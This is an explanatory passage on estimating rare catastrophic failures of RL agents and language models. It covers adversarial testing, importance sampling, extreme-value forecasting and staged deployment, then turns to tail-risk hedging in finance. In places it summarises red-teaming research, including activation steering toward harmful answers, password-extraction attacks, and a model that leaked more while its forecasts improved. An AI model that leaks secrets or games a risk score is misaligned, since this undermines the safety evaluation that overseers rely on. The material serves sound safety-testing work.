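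| Task | Random runs to find a failure | Guided runs to find a failure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Training the standing agent took just under 300,000 runs. A random test of 300,000 runs would still have a 6.5% chance of finding no failure. Guided search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

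Uesato and colleagues also used the same predictor to choose among 50 versions of the standing agent saved during training. By the end of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so a tester would have had no basis for choosing among those 36. Testing guided by the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable.

The method works only if the final agent fails in similar ways to earlier versions. Suppose early versions of a trading agent lose money by trading too often, and the final version no longer does this but doubles its stake after six losses in a row. A tester using a predictor trained on the early losses would probably test the final version in the wrong markets.

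Replaying old failures is even less reliable. In the standing task, it usually found failures faster than random testing, but for one agent it found none, because that agent could now handle the replayed situations. *DreamTest* (2026), which presents a more recent method of this kind, warns that failures recorded during training may be out of date, and that a search starting from known failures may only find them again. It therefore re-runs each situation with the final agent and counts only new failures. Under these stricter rules, its best searches found more failures on average than rival methods.

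Researchers have also applied adversarial search to robots. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to objects' shapes to find catastrophic failures that standard tests miss, in tasks such as opening drawers and grasping. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) tries to predict how a robot will perform in unusual conditions without running it there. This avoids damaging the robot, but the tester gets a prediction instead of an observed failure.

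*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that an attack that works against one agent often fails against another, so testers need a large and varied set of attacks. It also gives an example in which using the mean or median result across attacks ranks an agent with catastrophic failures above one with none.

A successful search doesn't show how often the policy fails in normal use. Guided search took 33 runs to find a fall by an agent that normally falls once in 110,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Red teaming shows where and how the model fails, but not how probable the failure is.

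### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling, which can estimate a new policy's results from an old policy's records, can also estimate a rare failure rate. The tester draws situations from a distribution Q in which failures are common. Each failure then gets a weight, the situation's probability in normal use, P, divided by its probability under Q. If c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate after n runs is

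p̂ = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Suppose a policy always fails in one situation, which comes up once in 10,000 uses, and never fails otherwise. The tester makes that situation come up in half the test runs, so each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 100 runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. An ordinary test of 100 runs would have a 99% chance of finding no failures.

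Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose Q. They drew situations at random, kept each with probability √f(x), and ran the agent only in those they kept. Their estimate is

p̂ = (average of √f over all situations) × (1/n) × Σ cᵢ/√f(xᵢ).

Calculating the average takes little compute because it requires running only the predictor, not the agent. If f is accurate, the square root gives the least variable estimate. To come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, the method needed 750 runs in the driving task, compared with 11,000 for random testing. In the standing task, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail.

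Xu and colleagues change the environment at every step, not only at the start. They train an adversary to steer events towards failure, then correct for the changed probabilities. In a small grid world where the agent failed about 0.4% of the time, their method needed about 550 runs, compared with 19,300 for ordinary testing. It requires a simulator whose probabilities the tester can adjust, which isn't possible on a real road or in a real market.

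With language models, the tester can change the model instead of the situation. Angell and colleagues add a pattern of internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely, then sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

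The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a question. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was just under one in a million. A rewording that made no attempt to trick the model raised the estimate to 19%.

### When the sample misses a type of failure

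Suppose the policy in the small example also fails in another situation, which comes up once in 1,000 uses. The policy's true failure rate is then 0.0011. The tester doesn't know about this situation, which has only a one in 10,000 chance of coming up in each test run. The situation's weight is 0.001/0.0001 = 10.

In 99% of tests of 100 runs, the situation never comes up, and the estimate stays near 0.0001, which is 11 times too low. In almost all the other tests, it comes up once and adds 10/100 = 0.1, which makes the estimate about 90 times too high. The errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased, but a single test will nearly always make the policy look safer than it is.

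Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated how often versions of the language model Qwen3-8B write insecure code. They took two versions, from earlier and later in training on secure coding, and exaggerated the difference between them in the unsafe direction until failures became common. They then calculated two estimates from about 1,000 of the amplified model's answers. One reweighted the failures, and the other measured how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changed with amplification and extended a line with that slope back to the normal model.

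The table shows each estimate divided by the rate from a much larger direct count, so 1 means the two match exactly. Coverage is the share of the normal model's failures whose insecure program also appeared in the amplified sample.

| Failures per 10,000 answers | Coverage | Reweighting | Extended line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
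| 39 | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 72 | 100% | 0.94 | 1.21 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate is 77 times too low. A second reweighting method, with a separately chosen sample, was about 60 times too low, so the agreement between the two didn't show that either was accurate. Extending the line worked better when coverage was poor, and reweighting worked better when it was nearly complete. A tester wouldn't know which case applied, because measuring coverage requires the large direct count that both methods are meant to avoid.

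The extended line came within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 cases, which included many simpler ones. Calculating both estimates takes almost no extra work, and a large gap between them is a sign that at least one is wrong. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running ordinary trials alongside importance sampling, which at most doubles the amount of testing. In the small example, 3,000 ordinary runs would have a 95% chance of exposing the failure that the tester didn't know about.

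### Extrapolating from inside the model

Importance sampling has to produce some failures before it can weight them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for a method that would work even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. They studied very small language models and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

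Their main alternative runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and splits its internal activity on each into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the rare output. The count is right if the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which can bias the result.

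Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best overall. Extrapolating from internal activity is still more a research direction than a test to rely on.

### Forecasting from near-misses

An engineer with 50 years of river levels can estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 200 years by studying the highest levels on record. Such estimates rely on a branch of statistics called extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the level rises by about the same amount each time the flood becomes ten times rarer. The highest levels therefore fall close to a straight line when plotted against rarity on a logarithmic scale, and a forecaster can extend that line to estimate rarer floods.

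Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to questions that might make a language model misbehave. For each question in a test set, they estimate p, the probability of a bad answer, and convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The forecast for the highest score among n questions is then

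ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a bad answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Drawing the line through these two points gives the forecasts in the last two rows:

| Number of questions | Chance of a bad answer to the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
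| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A test with one answer to each of 1,000 questions would probably have found no bad answers at all.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

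Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. They also assumed that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source, but people trying to misuse a model will change their questions when the first ones fail.

A tester can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages, without extrapolating. Eshra and colleagues draw random prompts, keep the worst tenth, generate variations at least as bad as the mildest prompt kept, and repeat. If three stages each keep a tenth and 20% of the last group crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. They used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies, with as few as 200 tests. The results apply only to their artificial prompts, and they say the estimates shouldn't be read as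 rates in normal use.

Both methods need a score that rises before the failure, and the profits of a hidden-tail strategy usually don't provide one. The bet that gains 1 or loses 150, for example, gains exactly 1 every time until the loss. For a trading policy, a better score would be the share of its capital tied up in margin, or the size of its largest position after a run of losses.

### When the forecast is too low

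In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on eleven language models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used real prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection of conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. From 44 prompts, they forecast the highest probability in much larger sets.

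For each of the eleven models, the forecast was too low for at least some sizes of the larger set. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. A developer who relied on the forecast would have been falsely reassured. However, this result comes from one score on one collection of prompts, and 44 is a small sample.

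The forecast can also be too high. When Schwarzer and Niekum used samples of 5,000 to forecast five other scores, including the length of a reply and its toxicity, the forecast was too high on average for four of them. They think several of these errors arose mainly because the scores have an upper limit, so the true values level off as they approach it while the forecast line keeps rising.

Another, more dangerous error arises when a test contains no example of the failure, and a better curve can't fix it. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about 100. A second model that always refuses such requests but otherwise behaves identically would nearly always get the same test scores, so any forecast based on those scores would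 be the same for both models and wrong about at least one.

Bahadur and Savage's argument about averages also applies to near-misses. A near-miss is informative about a failure only if the same weakness causes both. If a car often brakes late in rain, that is some warning of a serious crash in rain, but not of a software fault that appears only on 29 February. Somebody has to read the code or think of testing that date to find the fault.

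### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small sample and a much larger one, use the small sample to forecast the worst scores in the larger one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

In the two main test settings, the small sample usually lacks a rare, dangerous kind of input. In one, a language model has to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts are attacks optimised to extract it. In the other, an agent crosses a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. On new examples, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for the passwords and 14 for the grid, which means the typical error fell by factors of about 8 and 4.

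The password result is more impressive, because training the model simply to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the grid, ordinary training for better results reduced it by a factor of 15, and the new method did no better until the researchers also corrected each forecast for its usual bias. The factors were then 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

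Accurate forecasts don't make a model safe. In one version of the password task, the forecasts' squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The model became more predictable partly by becoming worse. To prevent this, the main method uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

Training against a score can also make it a poor measure, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

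On the toxic prompts, the first attempts broke the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept nearly all replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The method needs a large training set that already contains the rare kind of input. In the password and grid tasks, the researchers knew which kind of input this was because they had put it in themselves. They tested the trained models only on new examples of the same kinds.

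## Deciding how much to allow when the tail stays uncertain

After every available check, a reviewer may not know whether the bet that gains 1 or loses 150 wins 99% of the time, which loses money on average, or 99.5%, which makes money. The reviewer can reject it, pay someone else to cover the worst of the loss, or allow it only on a small scale. The developer of a learned policy can also change what training rewards.

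The table shows the average result per trial of the first three choices.

| Choice | Average at a 99% win rate | Average at a 99.5% win rate | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet as it is | −0.51 | +0.245 | 150 |
| Reject it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap the loss at 20, for a price of 1.3 | −0.51 | −0.405 | 21.3 |
| Cap the loss at 20, for a price of 0.65 | +0.14 | +0.245 | 20.65 |
| Bet one tenth as much | −0.051 | +0.0245 | 15 |

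### Insuring the loss

Suppose an insurer agrees to cover any loss beyond 20, so it pays 130 whenever the bet loses. At a 99% win rate, the fair price is 0.01 × 130 = 1.3 per trial. An ordinary trial now brings 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, and a bad one brings −21.3. The average is

0.99 × (−0.3) + 0.01 × (−21.3) = −0.51.

Fair insurance leaves the average result unchanged but reveals it sooner. The insured strategy loses money on every trial, while the uninsured one needs 69 trials for an even chance of showing any loss. A reviewer can see this without running a trial, because a quote above 1, the gain from a win, means insured trials will lose money. At a 99.5% win rate, the fair price is 0.65 and insured trials gain 0.35.

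The test needs a fair price, which depends on the same probability the reviewer couldn't measure. An insurer who has seen only the same clean record is guessing too, but the quote is useful if the insurer knows more, perhaps from inspecting the positions or covering many similar strategies. If the insurer charges 0.65 for the bet that wins 99% of the time, the buyer makes money, but only because the insurer loses 0.65 a trial on average. Insurers also charge extra to cover their costs and risk. The better bet stays profitable up to a price of 0.895, 38% above its fair price.

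The insurer must also be able to pay. It is running a hidden-tail strategy too, collecting small premiums and occasionally owing 130. An insurer with only 30 in reserve can charge less than other insurers because it will never pay in full, and its client's record will look excellent until the client loses 120 plus the premium. If the insurer covers many clients against the same crash, they will all claim at once.

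Traders can buy a version of this cover on an options exchange. The fund that sold 15 puts with a strike price of 4,500 could buy 15 with a strike of 4,000. Puts that far below the market usually have a higher implied volatility. At an implied volatility of 30%, the 15 puts would cost about $30,000 under the Black–Scholes formula, out of the $53,000 the fund collected. The fund's largest possible loss at expiry would drop from about $6.7 million to about $727,000. That is still 73% of its capital, so the fund should probably sell fewer puts as well.

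### Cutting the stake

Betting a tenth as much cuts the damage to a tenth, but a bet that loses on average still loses on average.

A smaller stake can make a strategy viable when it earns money on average but risks ruin. The earlier account, which grew 2% with each win and lost everything one time in 100, had a 0.66% chance of surviving 500 trials. If the owner halves the exposure, each win adds 1% and each loss takes half the account. With the expected five losses in 500 trials, the account grows to 1.01^495 × 0.5^5 = 4.3 times its starting size.

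To limit the damage from one loss, the reviewer needs to know how large the loss can be, but not how likely it is. Someone who can afford to lose 1,000 can take a bet that wins 1 or loses 150 at up to about 6.7 times that size. For a strategy with no maximum loss, such as selling uncovered calls, no stake is small enough to guarantee survival.

### Raising the stake in stages

A common compromise is to start small and expand after each stage that passes without problems. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find support for this in an economic model of technologies such as generative AI. In their model, when society can learn about the risks over time, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

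How fast to expand is a harder question. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out an answer for self-driving vehicles. The reviewer first states P, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause an accident. If a faulty system fails with probability q on each trial, the chance that n clean trials will be followed by m more is

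[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

The method assumes whichever q makes this chance lowest. The answer then depends only on P and on the length of the next stage compared with the clean record so far. Here is the P that a reviewer needs to be 95% sure of a clean next stage:

| Length of next stage, compared with the clean record | P needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 7% |
| 20% | 50% |
| The same | 82% |
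| 5 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

After 50 clean trials, a reviewer who began 50% sure there was no tail loss can allow 10 more, and one who began 82% sure can allow 50 more. To allow a very long next stage, the reviewer must have been about 95% sure before the first trial, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

In one example from Bishop and colleagues, the reviewer is 80% sure that a car is about as safe as an average human driver, and accepts a 10% risk of an accident in each stage. The next stage can then cover three times as many vehicle-months as the record so far. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After those 13 vehicle-months without an accident, the nine cars can drive 39 more, or 4.3 months each. Bishop and colleagues warn that this shortcut holds only for early testing.

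The calculation treats each trip as separate evidence. That is reasonable for cars on different roads, but putting ten times as much money into one trading strategy doesn't produce ten times as much evidence, because the same market crash would hit all the money.

A bad strategy can also pass every stage. Suppose a reviewer runs the 1 / −150 bet for 50 trials at a stake of 1, then 50 at a stake of 10, then continues at a stake of 100, stopping at the first loss. The loss comes in the first stage 39.5% of the time and in the second 23.9%. In the remaining 36.6% of cases, it comes at the full stake and costs 15,000, after the first two stages have earned only 550. Staging still reduces the average loss to about 2,010, from 5,100 for someone who starts at a stake of 100.

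Safe Autonomy's *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) objects that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, as does releasing software updates in phases. It proposes basing expansion on the safety case, the full argument that the vehicle is safe. The two positions are closer than they look, since P has to come from something like a safety case. But a developer who picks a high P without good reasons can justify almost any expansion.

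Conditions can also change between stages. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a clean record in one setting is worth in another. In its example, a vehicle has completed 200 clean trials in the new setting. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises confidence in its safety from 84.4% to only 89.9%, and more trials in the old setting would hardly help. A strategy tested in calm markets has the same problem when markets become turbulent.

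### Training on an estimate of the extreme tail

Developers can also make the training score more sensitive to rare losses, for example by using CVaR at 99.9%. The score then depends on only the worst 50 of 50,000 simulated histories, so a few unusual ones can dominate it.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use extreme value theory to get more out of the same data. During training, their method picks a threshold u that somewhere between 1% and 20% of losses exceed. It fits a standard curve to the amounts by which they exceed it, then estimates CVaR as

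u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Here σ is the scale of the excess losses, and ξ is higher when very large losses are more common. The ratio s is the share of losses above u divided by the share that CVaR averages. If 1% of losses exceed u = 10 and CVaR averages the worst 0.1%, then s = 10. With σ = 4 and ξ = 0.25, the estimated CVaR is 31.9.

An earlier version of the method, in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024), had to recalculate this estimate for every adjustable number in the policy. The new hedging network has nearly 10,000 of these numbers, and the new method calculates all their adjustments together.

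The agents hedged a call option with a strike price of 140 on an asset that started at 100, with 63 days to expiry. In the simulated market, the price jumped about once every ten years, typically by almost 50%. One agent trained on the extreme-value estimate and the other on ordinary CVaR. Both had the same network, data and borrowing limit, and the limit prevented doubling. Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested both agents on 100,000 new histories, and on 3,000 from the 0.1% of cases in which the option paid out most.

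| Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All histories, average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All histories, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| All histories, largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme histories, average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme histories, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme histories, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The new agent lost 43% less on average in the extreme histories and earned the same average profit overall. It still had an advantage in the extreme histories when the researchers cut the training data from 400,000 histories to 50,000.

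The improvement in total risk is probably much smaller than 43%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin chose the extreme histories by the option's payout rather than by the agents' losses. Over four training runs, the two methods had similar CVaR at 99.9% on new data. The new agent may therefore have reduced its losses in the largest price jumps while doing no better in other bad cases. The researchers caution against reading the result as a 43% reduction in overall risk.

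The method also needs large losses to extrapolate from. The simulator's price jumps produced them, but a track record of the 1 / −150 bet contains none until the bet first loses.

### What caution costs

Rejecting every unproven strategy means losing some good ones. A bet with a 99.5% win rate would fail the test that requires 451 clean trials about 90% of the time. A reviewer who can afford the loss of 150 may reasonably ask for fewer trials. Suppose the reviewer knows that the win rate is either 99% or 99.5% and initially thinks the two are equally likely. Accepting the bet makes sense once the chance that its win rate is 99.5% exceeds 0.51/(0.51 + 0.245), or 67.5%, which takes 146 clean trials. This shorter test would be reckless for someone who would be ruined by the loss.

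A strict training score can also produce an agent that does nothing. An agent that is trained only on CVaR at 99.9% and can stay out will refuse a bet that gains 1,000 with 99% probability and otherwise loses 1, because the worst 0.1% of outcomes are all losses. The hedging agents did not have this problem because they had already sold an option, so doing nothing was also risky. An agent that can stay out needs both some reward for its average result and a limit on its largest loss.

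Protection can also cost too much. The investment firm AQR and Universa, a fund that Nassim Taleb advises, argued about this after shares crashed in early 2020. Universa returned 3,612% in March, according to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return*. Universa told investors in a letter that a portfolio with 3.3% in its fund and the rest in the S&P 500 would have avoided a loss that month, and had beaten the index since March 2008. The 3,612% and the 3.3% can't have the same base, since a gain that large on 3.3% of a portfolio would have more than doubled the whole portfolio.

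AQR's *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) replies that the strategies that gain the most in a crash probably lose most or all of their allocated money in good times, perhaps many times over. The Irrelevant Investor's *How to Protect Your Portfolio* (2020) reports AQR's finding that buyers of out-of-the-money puts lost money in every decade of about 35 years of data, despite several crashes. Taleb called two of AQR's reports flawed, according to Advisor Perspectives' *empirical support for tail risk strategies* (2020). Universa sells crash protection and AQR runs competing strategies, so both firms had a financial interest in the dispute.

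Dew-Becker and Giglio offer more neutral evidence. They find that, after adjusting for the market's movements, index puts lost heavily until about 2010 but had a total return of zero from March 2009 to December 2022. This is compatible with AQR's finding because a put is a bet against shares, so even a fairly priced one usually loses money while shares rise. Protection was probably overpriced before 2010 and has been closer to fairly priced since.

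The Californian pension fund CalPERS dropped its Universa crash protection in October 2019 because it cost too much. BSIC, a student investment club, cites an estimate that the protection would have earned about $1 billion in the first quarter of 2020. The decision may still have been reasonable, because CalPERS had to judge the price without knowing when a crash would come. Buying protection brings frequent small losses and a rare large gain, the opposite of a hidden-tail strategy, and a short record is just as poor a guide to its value.

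In *Tail Risk Hedging*, AQR prefers trend following, which means buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling. It did well in the slow decline of 2022, when, in AQR's view, many option strategies gained less than investors had hoped. But a trend follower has to wait for prices to start falling, so only a contract such as a put can cap an overnight loss.
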